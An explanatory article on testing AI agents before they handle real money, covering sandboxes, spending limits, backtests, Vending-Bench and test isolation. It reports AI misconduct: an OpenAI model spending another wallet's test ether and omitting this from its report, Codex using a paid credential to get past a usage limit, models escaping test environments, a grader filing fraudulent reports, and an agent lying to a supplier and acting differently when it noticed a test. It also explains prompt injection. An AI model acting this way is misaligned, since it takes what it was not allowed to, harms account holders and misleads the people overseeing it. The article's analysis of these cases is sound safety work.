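# Testing AI agents before giving them real money: sandboxes, spending limits and staged access

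## What changes when an agent can spend money

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. The tools may include a web browser, a programming environment or an email account, and companies have begun to add ways to pay. Stripe, a payments company, has connected its consumer wallet, Link, to Muse, a personal agent from Meta. Muse can check out at more than a million businesses, with the customer approving each purchase. Other agents trade on exchanges or pay other programs for data, sometimes in fractions of a cent.

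*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents in commerce, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for a narrower group of agents that keep funds or payment credentials from one task to the next, deal with outside systems such as exchanges, and plan and execute transactions themselves without a person approving each one. Muse falls outside that definition because it asks for approval first, but a developer can turn an agent like Muse into an autonomous financial agent by removing a confirmation step.

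Developers limit the damage from an agent's mistakes mainly by testing it with pretend money, then giving it small real sums under spending limits, approvals and some means of stopping it. The mistakes each safeguard can catch depend on the stage of a payment at which it acts.

### From text to transfer

A language model produces only text. In an agent, some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it information, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan call this code scaffolding in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), and note that it may also check whether a tool is safe to use.

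Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* gives the example of an agent buying a 35-dollar book. The model first writes a request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase, which doesn't move any money. The harness can then run the request or return an error, so it is the first place where the purchase can be refused. For example, a developer might have written a rule that rejects any amount over 20 dollars, or any seller not on an allowlist of recipients the agent may pay.

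If the harness runs the request, Link shows it to the customer, who has 30 minutes to approve or decline. (Some payment protocols record this permission in a payment mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy.) The agent writes the explanation the customer sees, which must use at least 100 characters to say what the agent is buying and why. A customer who reads only that explanation is checking the agent's account of the purchase, which will repeat any misunderstanding the agent has of the task.

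After approval, Link gives the agent a card number that works once, so the agent never receives the customer's real card number. Stripe advises developers of hosted agents to write even the one-time number to a file, because card details in a program's ordinary output can remain in the model's transcripts and in logs. The agent then enters the number at the seller's checkout, where the purchase can still fail, for example if the site blocks bots. If the checkout accepts the card, the card network sends an authorisation request to the card's issuer, which can decline it.

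A business that issues its own cards to agents can take part in that last decision. Under Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the business receives a message about each attempted charge with the seller's name and category, the amount, and any labels the business attached to the card, such as an order number or the intended seller. The business's program has two seconds by default to approve or decline the charge, which is too short for a person to review it. If the program doesn't respond in time, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so a payment may still go through when the program has crashed, depending on those rules.

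The route is shorter on a cryptocurrency exchange. The harness sends an order with an API key, which identifies the account and carries permissions. If the order falls outside those permissions, the exchange returns an error. Otherwise, it tries to match the order with another customer's.

A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, has no issuer to approve or decline a payment. The harness or a wallet service signs the transaction with a private key, the secret number that controls an account, and sends it to the network. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide from ethereum.org, explains that the signature proves the transaction came from the account and that a counter prevents anyone from running the same signed transaction twice. Neither check covers the reason for the payment or whether the owner meant this recipient to have the money, so a payment usually has to be refused on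 those grounds before it is signed.

Some protocols add an intermediary. One is x402, which lets a web server require payment before it supplies data. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the steps: the server replies with payment instructions, the agent's software constructs a payment, an intermediary called a facilitator verifies and settles it, and the server releases the data. The facilitator's check shows that the payment is valid, but not that the agent should have made it.

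A payment can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) tested four protocols, including x402, in 86 verification cases and found that individually valid steps can combine to produce inconsistent results. Many of the violations appeared only when software retried a request, ran several sessions at once or reused a credential. For example, a retry after a lost reply could buy the same book twice. Stripe lets developers prevent this by attaching a label to each intended purchase. A repeated request with the same label returns the original response instead of making another purchase. This works only if the harness reuses the label for a retry and never for a different purchase.

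### Four ways of giving an agent money

An agent's owner can choose among several credentials, and the choice settles much of what a mistake can cost.

| Credential | What the holder can do | Who can revoke it | When a payment becomes final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment link | Collect money, but not spend it | The owner of the seller's account | Depends on how the customer paid; card payments remain open to dispute |
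| Card | Buy from sellers that accept it, within its limits | The business that issued it to the agent, or the card issuer | Usually settles in one or two days, with a period for disputes afterwards |
| Exchange key | Read, trade or withdraw, according to its permissions | The account holder or the exchange | A trade, ordinarily when the exchange fills the order; a withdrawal, when the network that carries it makes it final |
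| Blockchain private key | Everything that the account can do | Nobody; the owner can only move the remaining funds elsewhere | Within a fraction of a second or after many minutes, depending on the blockchain |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's offices. The agent could create payment links, which are web addresses where customers pay the agent's owner, so it could collect payment before ordering goods. It could not make payments itself and had to go to a person for every purchase. This kept the agent from making a mistaken purchase on its own, but it could still lose money by setting prices too low. In an earlier phase, the same shop had sold goods far below cost.

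A card lets the agent spend while giving the owner a good deal of control. The owner can cap each purchase or each month's total, restrict the card to airlines and hotels, for example, and freeze it with a single command. These controls leave a gap, because the issuer authorises an expected amount and the seller may charge a different one at settlement. In Stripe's example, a business authorises $75, the seller takes $92, and the business has to dispute the extra $17.

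Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers limit what each API key can do. Kraken has separate permissions for reading balances, placing orders and withdrawing funds. It advises customers to enable withdrawals only on keys that need them, and to restrict each key to the IP addresses from which the trading system runs. Coinbase has coarser permissions called view, trade, transfer and receive, where "transfer" includes sending funds off the platform. An agent without permission to withdraw cannot send the balance to a stranger, but it can still lose the money by buying at bad prices or by trading so often that fees consume it.

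A private key has no such divisions. Anyone who obtains a copy has the same control over the account as the owner, and no company can cancel the copy. An agent can use a blockchain without holding the key, though. Circle's wallets for agents split control between two key shares and expose neither to the agent. The owner sets spending limits and allowlists, and Circle screens each transfer against sanctions rules before it goes to the network. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls it unacceptable to let an agent use either an unconstrained private key or an unconstrained company card. This qualifies the comparison in the table, because a card without limits may expose its owner to a larger loss than a blockchain wallet with a low cap. The two still differ in how easily the owner can recover money after it is sent.

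### When a payment is final

Finality is the point after which the system that carried a payment cannot reverse it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024) define final settlement similarly, as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer". The recipient may still choose to send the money back.

On a blockchain, a transaction enters a block before it is final. Until it is final, the network may still replace that block if the chain temporarily splits in two, as Chainlink's *Finality and Confidence Levels* explains. Full finality takes around 13 minutes on Ethereum, according to CoinGape's *Solana’s Alpenglow Goes Live, Aiming for 40x Faster Finality* (2026). On Solana, another blockchain, an upgrade on 21 October 2026 cut it from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds, a figure from the developer, Anza, reported in The Block's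 *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). The upgrade mainly helps recipients, who can credit a deposit sooner. It makes little difference to someone who sends a payment by mistake, because a person could hardly have noticed the mistake within 12.8 seconds.

Card payments allow much more time to contest a purchase. A business that uses Stripe's cards has 110 days after a transaction clears to submit a dispute, but the dispute may fail. If an agent buys the wrong printer from an honest seller, at the advertised price and with a valid card, its owner has few grounds for a dispute.

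*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that payments an agent has already requested may still go through after it stops, or may have outcomes that nobody yet knows. An owner who switches off an agent therefore still has to find out which payments it requested and what happened to them.

### Why a wrong payment differs from a wrong answer

A wrong payment can take effect before anyone has a chance to doubt it, whereas a wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody relies on it. Other actions can also do harm this way. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with access to a user's computer that made changes that left the machine unusable. But the owner can repair a computer without anyone else's consent, while money sent to the wrong place is in practice controlled by a recipient who may want to keep it. Mao and colleagues list irreversibility among the features of finance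 that researchers on language-model security often overlook.

An agent that can spend money also attracts thieves. Their best-known method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a tool's description, to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It can work because the owner's instructions and the attacker's both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which malicious instructions in an email allowed testers to extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also name unauthorised purchases as a possible result of the same technique. If an agent can pay, an attacker can take money directly instead of stealing information and selling it. Because the harness uses a genuine credential, a card issuer or blockchain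 may not detect anything wrong with the payment.

An attacker does not always need hidden text. Anthropic's staff pressed the shop's agent for discounts and tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. They did so largely for fun, and when they tired of it, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. Strangers with a financial motive might be more persistent. Agents can also lose money without theft, as when one named Lobstar Wilde accidentally transferred tokens in February 2026, a case covered in a later section.

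### The usual stages

These risks give developers a reason to hand over money in stages, each with a fixed set of funds, permissions and supervision. A common sequence has four stages. The first is a simulation, in which software supplies the money and the customers or market. The second is a paper account, which combines real market prices with pretend money, or a test network, a copy of a blockchain whose tokens are meant to have no monetary value. Stripe's test mode is similar but for purchases. It returns a test card number and never charges the customer. The third stage is a live pilot, which uses deliberately small amounts of real money. If the pilot goes well, the fourth stage is wider access.

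With staged access, an agent's owner gives it no money at first, then a sum the owner can afford to lose, and later more. Circle tells users of its trading wallets to start with small amounts and check that their approach works before scaling up.

Who the agent trades with also changes, from simulated customers to colleagues and then to the public. Anthropic gave this as part of its reason for opening a real shop, writing that simulations "only get you so far" and that the shop exposed the company to the variety of situations that arise when a model has autonomy.

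A user can widen an agent's permissions on a single account. An exchange customer might first give the agent a key that can only read balances, later replace it with one that can trade, and never issue one that can withdraw funds.

Mao and colleagues offer a scale for supervising agents. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it executes types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it acts across a broad range under set policies, with periodic review. At level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, which announced Stripe's Link wallet for agents, describes a planned move along this scale. At launch customers had to approve every request, but Stripe intended to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking.

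The four don't have to change at the same time. Anthropic's agent dealt with real customers and real revenue while a person still made its purchases. A developer could also give an agent 50 dollars and no supervision. Changing one thing at a time makes a later loss easier to explain, but it makes the trial longer.

This sequence of practices is not a shared standard. Circle does not specify what counts as a small amount, and Mao and colleagues' scale classifies agents by level but does not specify what an agent must do to move up. The underlying payment systems are also unsettled. According to the same survey, in early 2026 x402 had early users but no formal standard, and two proposed Ethereum standards for agents were still drafts. Two companies that each report a successful live pilot may therefore have run trials with very different sums, counterparties and degrees of human help.

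## Testing with pretend money

Developers can learn a good deal about an agent before it handles real money. Tests differ in fidelity, which is how closely they match the live environment, and a single test can copy some features closely and others not at all. A paper account, for example, shows live share prices, but nobody takes the other side of the agent's trades. Developers need to know which features of a live payment a test copies, because a good result is evidence only about those features.

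### Six kinds of test

In a simulation, customers, sellers and prices can react to the agent's actions, but only according to rules or models the developer chose.

In a backtest, the harness shows the agent the prices and news from one past day, records its trades, and moves on to the next day. At the end, it calculates what the trades would have earned. A backtest can cover years of trading in hours, but past prices don't react to the agent's orders.

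A replay starts from a recorded situation, such as the messages and balances an agent had just before a bad purchase. The developer runs the agent again from that point, and can repeat the test after every change to the agent's instructions. Once the agent does something different from what it did in the recording, the recording can't show how the seller would have responded. A later section describes replay tests before a trading tournament on a blockchain.

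With a paper account, the provider's software uses live market data to determine whether each pretend order would have gone through and at what price, a result traders call a fill.

On a test network, the agent signs transactions and sends them to a working blockchain. Prices there carry little information because nobody loses real money by trading at an absurd price.

In a dry run, the harness uses the live system to prepare a payment with the real recipient and amount, then logs it instead of sending it. On a blockchain, software can also calculate how a transaction would change current balances.

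| Test | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Whatever the developer builds in, which may include fees, delays and dishonest sellers | Anything the developer did not think of; real counterparties; real finality |
| Backtest | Past prices, and fees if the developer adds them | Counterparties that react to the agent, delays, attackers, finality |
| Replay | The prices, messages and any attack in one recorded situation | The consequences of a choice that differs from the record |
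| Paper account | Current prices, and often fees | The effect of the agent's own orders, some delays, thieves, finality |
| Test network | Signatures, program rules, fees in test tokens, and confirmation, though delays may differ | Meaningful prices, traders and thieves with money at stake, lasting losses |
| Dry run | Current prices, balances and permissions, and sometimes fees | Changes between the check and the payment, the recipient's response, finality |

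The right test depends on the fault a developer wants to find. To check that the harness doesn't pay twice after a lost reply, a developer needs realistic errors and delays but can invent the prices. Stripe's test mode suits this. Checking that a trading strategy makes money requires realistic prices and fills. The next section covers isolation, which determines whether a test can touch real accounts by accident.

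### Vending-Bench, a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built one of these simulations to find out whether an agent can stay on course through months of simple work. *Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders Backlund and Petersson (2025), puts agents in charge of an imaginary vending machine.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a real search engine to find wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, another language model, GPT-4o, writes the reply using information about that company from the web. To place an order, the agent must state the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage. The agent then instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person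 or robot on site, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

A formula simulates customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, the number of sales at that price and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. For example, with an elasticity of −1.5, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales by about 30%. The program adjusts the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products for sale. It then adds random noise and caps sales at the available stock.

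Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that 2025 test, averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived, took the resulting errors to mean the business had failed, and announced that it was closing. When the daily fee continued, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting the charges as a financial crime.

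Most failures began when the agent took the expected delivery date in a confirmation email as proof that the goods had arrived. A person could have fixed the problem by waiting a few hours. After one such mistake, an agent running on o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of the required format, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their memory was full. Each model received only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day that memory filled up. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

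Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the run to a simulated year and makes the business harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines. It also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. In the original test, the run with the highest net worth had piled up stock instead of cash.

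In the latest scores, from mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, averaged $14,428 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These balances leave out the cost of running the model for a simulated year, which is about $104 for Sol and $810 for Astra. The business starts with only $500, less than the cost of running Astra.

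The scores have risen a long way since 2025, though the rules have changed, so they aren't directly comparable. They are still far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The $844 in the original paper, by contrast, was the result of a person playing the game.

A final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending benchmark, says that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs therefore also reads the transcripts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have known the going rate or asked for an invoice, but in the simulation the false claim saved money. GPT-6 Sol kept goods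 that its suppliers had never charged for. In a live business, either behavior could lead to a dispute that would not affect the bank balance until much later.

### Why backtests overstate what a model can do

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as using information in a backtest that did not exist at the time being tested. A developer can prevent much of this in an ordinary trading program by withholding later data, but a language model may already have read that data in training. If a developer tests an agent on prices from February 2020, the agent may sell its shares because its model has read about the crash that followed. The backtest will then record a profit that the agent could not repeat in live trading, where its model cannot have read about what happens next.

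A search tool can cause the same problem. A live search engine may return articles published after the test date, or older pages edited since then.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o could recall past closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that the model's error was less than 1% for dates within its training period, but that errors "explode" for later dates. Recall this accurate would reveal the market's direction over most months or years, which is enough to make a mediocre strategy look good. It would not always settle whether to buy today or tomorrow, because the index can easily move by 1% in a day.

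A language model can recall a price without using it in a forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) models recall and use separately. It gives each company and period a number L, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the language model has memorised it. Another number, γ, sets how much of that memory reaches the forecast. Contamination grows in proportion to L when γ is above zero, but if γ is zero, the forecast is clean however much the model has memorised. A developer therefore has to test both for memorisation and for its influence on the agent's decisions.

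Some evidence suggests that the influence is large. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that in tests with FINSABER, a framework for testing trading strategies, much of the excess return from language models vanished after controls for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist, which leaves out the bankrupt ones. Because the result combines the two biases, it can't show how much of the lost return came from memory. *Look-Ahead-Bench* cites another study, by Li and colleagues, in which most published agents failed to beat simple comparison strategies when tested on periods after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

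Hiding the dates from the model may not help, since *Look-Ahead-Bench* also cites evidence that leakage can persist without them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that filtering the input data does not help either, because the memory is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Making a model forget would take a separate procedure for each share and date. The paper instead builds on a method that compares the model's output with and without the day's financial documents, to reduce the influence of what the model has memorised. Other researchers train models only on text from before each test date.

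A simpler remedy is to test only on dates after the model's knowledge cutoff, but developers may not know exactly when that was. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its vendor reports. This error is fairly harmless because it only makes the developer discard usable data. It is worse if the effective cutoff is later than reported, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* cites cases of models giving specific information about events after their stated cutoffs. Using only recent dates also shortens the test, and *FINCOSMOS* cites evidence that short test periods overstate the results of strategies based on language models.

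Backtests can also go wrong in more familiar ways. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested agents' trading decisions in a backtest, simulation, benchmark or live market. Only 47 reported transaction costs, and 50 reported splitting their data in time order. Costs can decide the result. If an agent buys and sells with its whole balance once a day at a fee of 0.1% per trade, and prices don't move, fees alone take about 39% of its money over 250 trading days.

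### A sale that a paper account gets wrong

With a paper account, an agent can't rely on memorised prices, because the prices it will trade at don't exist yet. The main weakness of a paper account is that it fills orders at the quoted price, which can be badly wrong for a large order in a small market. Many paper trades are too small to move a real market, so this does little harm in those cases.

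Many tokens trade through a pool, a program on a blockchain that holds two assets and exchanges one for the other. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $10,000, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, the quoted price is $10,000 divided by 1,000,000, or $0.01 per token. If an agent sells 500,000 tokens, a paper account that uses the quoted price credits it with $5,000.

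The pool would pay much less. After the sale it holds 1,500,000 tokens, and the product must still be 10,000,000,000, so it must hold about $6,667. The agent receives the rest of the original $10,000, about $3,333, which is an average of two-thirds of a cent per token. The quoted price falls to about $0.0044.

If a pool holds T tokens and D dollars, selling s tokens brings in D × s / (T + s) dollars. This is less than the seller would expect from the quoted price, by a fraction of s / (T + s). In a pool of 1 million tokens, selling 5,000 gives a shortfall of about 0.5%, which a developer might never notice, while selling 500,000 gives a shortfall of a third.

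The paper account's error also carries over into the next trade, because the pretend order never reached the pool and the quoted price is still $0.01. If the agent sells another 500,000 tokens, the paper account shows a total of $10,000, which is all the dollars the pool held. The real pool would have paid $5,000 for both sales.

A dry run against the pool's current balances would have given the correct figure before the agent signed anything, though another trader could still change the price before the transaction went through. A test network would apply the same formula to whatever amounts someone had put in the test pool, so its result would show that the agent can carry out a sale but not how much the sale would bring on the live network.

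### Faults that these tests find, and faults they miss

Tests with pretend money are good at finding faults that don't depend on whether the money is real. A tool call in the wrong format fails in a simulation just as it does in a live shop. Arithmetic is easy to check because the developer can compare each figure the agent reports with the ledger. Long simulations reveal when agents lose track of their orders after several weeks, which a developer would otherwise have to run a business for that long to discover. A failure in these tests is stronger evidence than a pass, because an agent that makes a ruinous mistake in one run out of 100 has about a 95% chance of getting through five runs without making it.

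Tests with pretend money show much less about what other people will do. The dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are simulated, while a real thief can study the agent, change tactics and wait until its account is worth robbing. Thieves have little reason to attack an agent on a test network, because the tokens are worthless. Even friendly customers may do things that a developer didn't plan for, as Anthropic's staff did when they tried to buy gold bars from the office shop. These tests also can't show whether a real recipient would return a mistaken payment.

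An agent may also behave differently because it has identified the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which are the three values in the 2025 design. The agent treated a supplier's closure as a set-up, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributed only part of the low score to this caution, so the balance may not reliably predict how the same agent would run a real shop.

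An agent that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect holds for agents that handle money, a developer who sees no misconduct in a simulation will not know whether the agent would behave as well with a live account.

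## When a test affects accounts and systems outside it

Testing with pretend money protects real accounts only if the agent's actions stay inside the test. Isolation is how reliably a test environment keeps them there, and it is separate from fidelity. A dry run has high fidelity because it uses the real recipient and balance, but one wrong setting may turn it into a real payment. A crude simulation can also have poor isolation if a developer runs it on a laptop with saved passwords and a browser logged in to a bank, because the agent may be able to reach the bank.

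### Why realistic tests are harder to contain

A realistic test usually needs live connections, which an agent can use in ways the developer didn't intend. An agent that compares current prices needs to open shops' websites, and it can use the same browser to submit an order. Blocking order forms helps, but the agent can still send out text by including it in the web address of a page it requests.

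| Live connection | What it adds to a test | What can get out | A closed substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | Current pages, prices and stock | Orders, sign-ups, messages, private data | Saved copies of pages |
| Email | Replies from real people | Promises and orders sent to strangers | A mail program that delivers only inside the test |
| Shop or exchange account | The live system's errors, delays and rules | Purchases and trades | The provider's test mode, with its own key |
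| Public test network | A working blockchain with other users | Transactions that change other people's test accounts | A private test blockchain on the developer's own machine |

Each substitute is less realistic than the live service it replaces. Saved pages go out of date, and the agent can't visit a page that nobody saved. But a developer can choose between the live service and a substitute separately for each connection. The original Vending-Bench combined live web search with simulated email, so the agent's orders never reached real wholesalers.

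A test environment may not be closed even if its builders intended it to be. In 2026, agents under evaluation at several laboratories reached real systems outside their tests. OpenAI reported that some of its models had gained access to the internet and to third-party systems, and Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* mentions similar conduct by models from Anthropic and other companies.

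### OpenAI's test-network case

On 26 June 2026, during training, an internal OpenAI research model paid for part of a coding task with test tokens from an account it had no permission to use. The model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, had to update a prototype cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a public test network for Ethereum. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* adds that the model could publish new smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, if it didn't find suitable ones there.

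Developers on Sepolia pay a fee in test ether to publish a contract, but OpenAI gave the model no wallet with test ether in it. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model was not allowed to spend from wallets it found on its own. Engadget quotes slightly weaker wording from OpenAI's report, which says the company "gave no permission" for such spending. The instructions may not have explicitly banned it.

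The model first tried services that give developers free test tokens. When these failed, it looked for an account that already had some. The owner of a crypto wallet can restore it from a recovery phrase, a list of words that generates the wallet's private keys. Some of these phrases are public because developers commonly use them for testing. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to public phrases and found one with enough tokens to cover the fee.

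The model's recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission. In the excerpts that Protos published, it noted that the key was public and that anyone could steal the funds at any time, then considered whether using them was ethical. It decided that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's currency had no value, then signed the transaction with the account's private key. CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* reports that the first attempts to send the transaction failed, so the model tried other network providers until one accepted it.

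The model wrote in its final report that it had published the contracts, but it left out whose tokens had paid the fee. CoinGape also reports that the saved results included 12 passing tests of the code and a successful build of the app. A reviewer who checked only whether the software worked would have had no reason to look further.

OpenAI discovered the payment on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. The company had expanded its monitoring that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. Most of the 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page took place in May or June and also came to light months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

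OpenAI published its account of the wallet case in mid-October. The company says it has added safeguards against live internet access in cases like this one, and that its monitoring now covers all its models' traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets online.

### Whether it matters that the tokens were worthless

The financial harm was probably close to nothing, because Sepolia's tokens have no cash value. Headlines that call the incident a robbery make it sound worse than it was. Anyone who knew the public phrase could have spent the same balance, and the model may have been right that nobody was relying on it. Outsiders can't check whether anyone was, because OpenAI redacted the address and the amount, and nobody has publicly identified the owner. Test tokens can still be useful, because a developer needs them to publish a contract on the network. The model had tried and failed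 to get them for free.

In the passage that The Block quotes, OpenAI objects that the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the account holder's consent. On this view, the model would have been wrong to spend the tokens even if its estimate was right, because the decision belonged to the account holder.

The argument is persuasive for agents that handle real money. An agent that spends whenever it expects no harm can do damage when it guesses wrong. It may not know, for example, that an apparently idle account holds next month's payroll. If the agent stops whenever it lacks permission, a wrong guess like this does no harm. Permission is also easier to check than harm. Before a test begins, a developer can list the accounts the agent may use, and software can then compare each payment with the list.

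It is less clear what the model would have done with real money. It gave two main reasons for spending the tokens, that they had no value and that the key was public. Only the second would have applied to real ether, and a single run can't show whether that reason would have been enough. The evidence therefore doesn't support the remark, which The Free Press Journal repeats from another outlet, that the model would have taken real ether on Ethereum's main network.

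The omission from the final report is harder to excuse, because it kept OpenAI from judging the matter in June. Engadget says the model hid the act, while OpenAI says it "did not disclose" it. The model may have concealed the payment deliberately, or it may have left out the source of a worthless fee as an unnecessary detail. Either way, anyone relying on the final report would not have learned about the payment.

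The design of the task also contributed. It required a fee, but OpenAI supplied no money to pay it and left the model with a live connection to a network full of other people's accounts. A small funded test wallet would have removed the model's immediate reason to look for money elsewhere, but the model could still have done so. A spending limit on that wallet would not have stopped the payment, because the money came from a different account.

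### A dry run that placed real orders

Isolation can also fail without any questionable decision by an agent. The developer of SpendShield, a program that checks agents' payments against a set of rules, describes one such failure on 9 August 2026. The developer's automation sent an online order marked "dry: true", expecting the server to return a price without buying anything. The server recognised only "?dry=1" and charged the developer for four real orders of ¥99 each.

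This is one developer's unverified account, published on a page promoting the program the developer wrote in response. The developer refers to both "my automation" and "my AI", so it isn't clear whether a language model placed the orders. The mistake is plausible, though, because many servers ignore any part of a request they don't recognise. If the dry-run instruction is misspelled, such a server treats the request as a valid order.

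The mistake was expensive because the server treated every request as a real purchase unless it received exactly the right instruction. By contrast, SpendShield only evaluates payments by default, and the developer must change a setting to allow real ones. If the developer forgets, the payment doesn't go through, which is annoying but costs nothing. SpendShield can protect only the payments that pass through it, so an agent with another way to pay could still spend money.

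### Keeping a test closed

A dry-run instruction is much less dangerous if the credential sent with it can't pay for anything. A developer should therefore give each test its own credentials, such as a test-mode key, an exchange key that can only read balances, or a wallet that has never held real money. The developer also has to remove the live credentials from anywhere the agent can reach, including files, environment settings and logged-in browsers. Telling the agent not to use them is weaker protection, because the developer has to think of every one.

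In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a subscription with a usage limit. When a session reached the limit, the agent wrote its own program to continue the work through OpenAI's metered service, which charges by use, and spent $453 in one day. The developer had forbidden it to use the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the metered service because they had no plan to use it. This is one user's account, and the work was an ordinary job, not a test. But the agent must have been able to reach a credential for the paid service that the developer had missed. Without one, it would have had to stop at the subscription limit.

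A test should also start with no live network access, and the developer should add only the connections it needs. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on similar advice, that system administrators should allow only necessary outgoing connections and use allowlists of approved addresses. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce the restriction, since an agent that can edit its own network settings can remove the restriction.

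An allowlist of approved connections would not have been enough in the Sepolia case. The task was to publish contracts on Sepolia, so the list would have had to include it, and the model could have used that connection to spend someone else's tokens. OpenAI's remedy of cutting off the live internet prevents this, but it also prevents the model from using the public test network. A private test blockchain would let the model practise publishing contracts with tokens the developer had created for it, though without the other users of a public network. If the test has to use Sepolia, the harness can hold the test wallet's key and be the only software with a connection to the network. It would then sign transactions from that wallet and block any that the agent had signed with another key.

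Finally, a developer needs to check what happened outside the test without relying on the agent's report. This can be simple for purchases, because a test with pretend money should produce no real charges. Even one charge in the card issuer's records means the test affected a real account. The developer can check an exchange's order history in the same way.

Checking OpenAI's own accounts would have missed the Sepolia payment, because the tokens came from someone else's account. To catch it, OpenAI would also have had to check what the model sent. The blockchain's public record showed which account had paid the fee. OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet, so a successful deployment was a reason to ask where the tokens had come from, though the source might have been innocent, such as a free token service.

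A log of outgoing connections that the agent can't edit can help with systems that have no public record. A long run can produce more logs than a person has time to read, so developers may want a second language model to read them, but that model can also be wrong. Forlini describes an automated grader at OpenAI that did not consistently flag another model's unauthorised access to data. In a separate incident on 6 October, one of the company's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Developers therefore need to check a grader's findings against the card issuer's or the blockchain's own records, which neither model can rewrite.

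## Shops run by agents, from simulation to a company card

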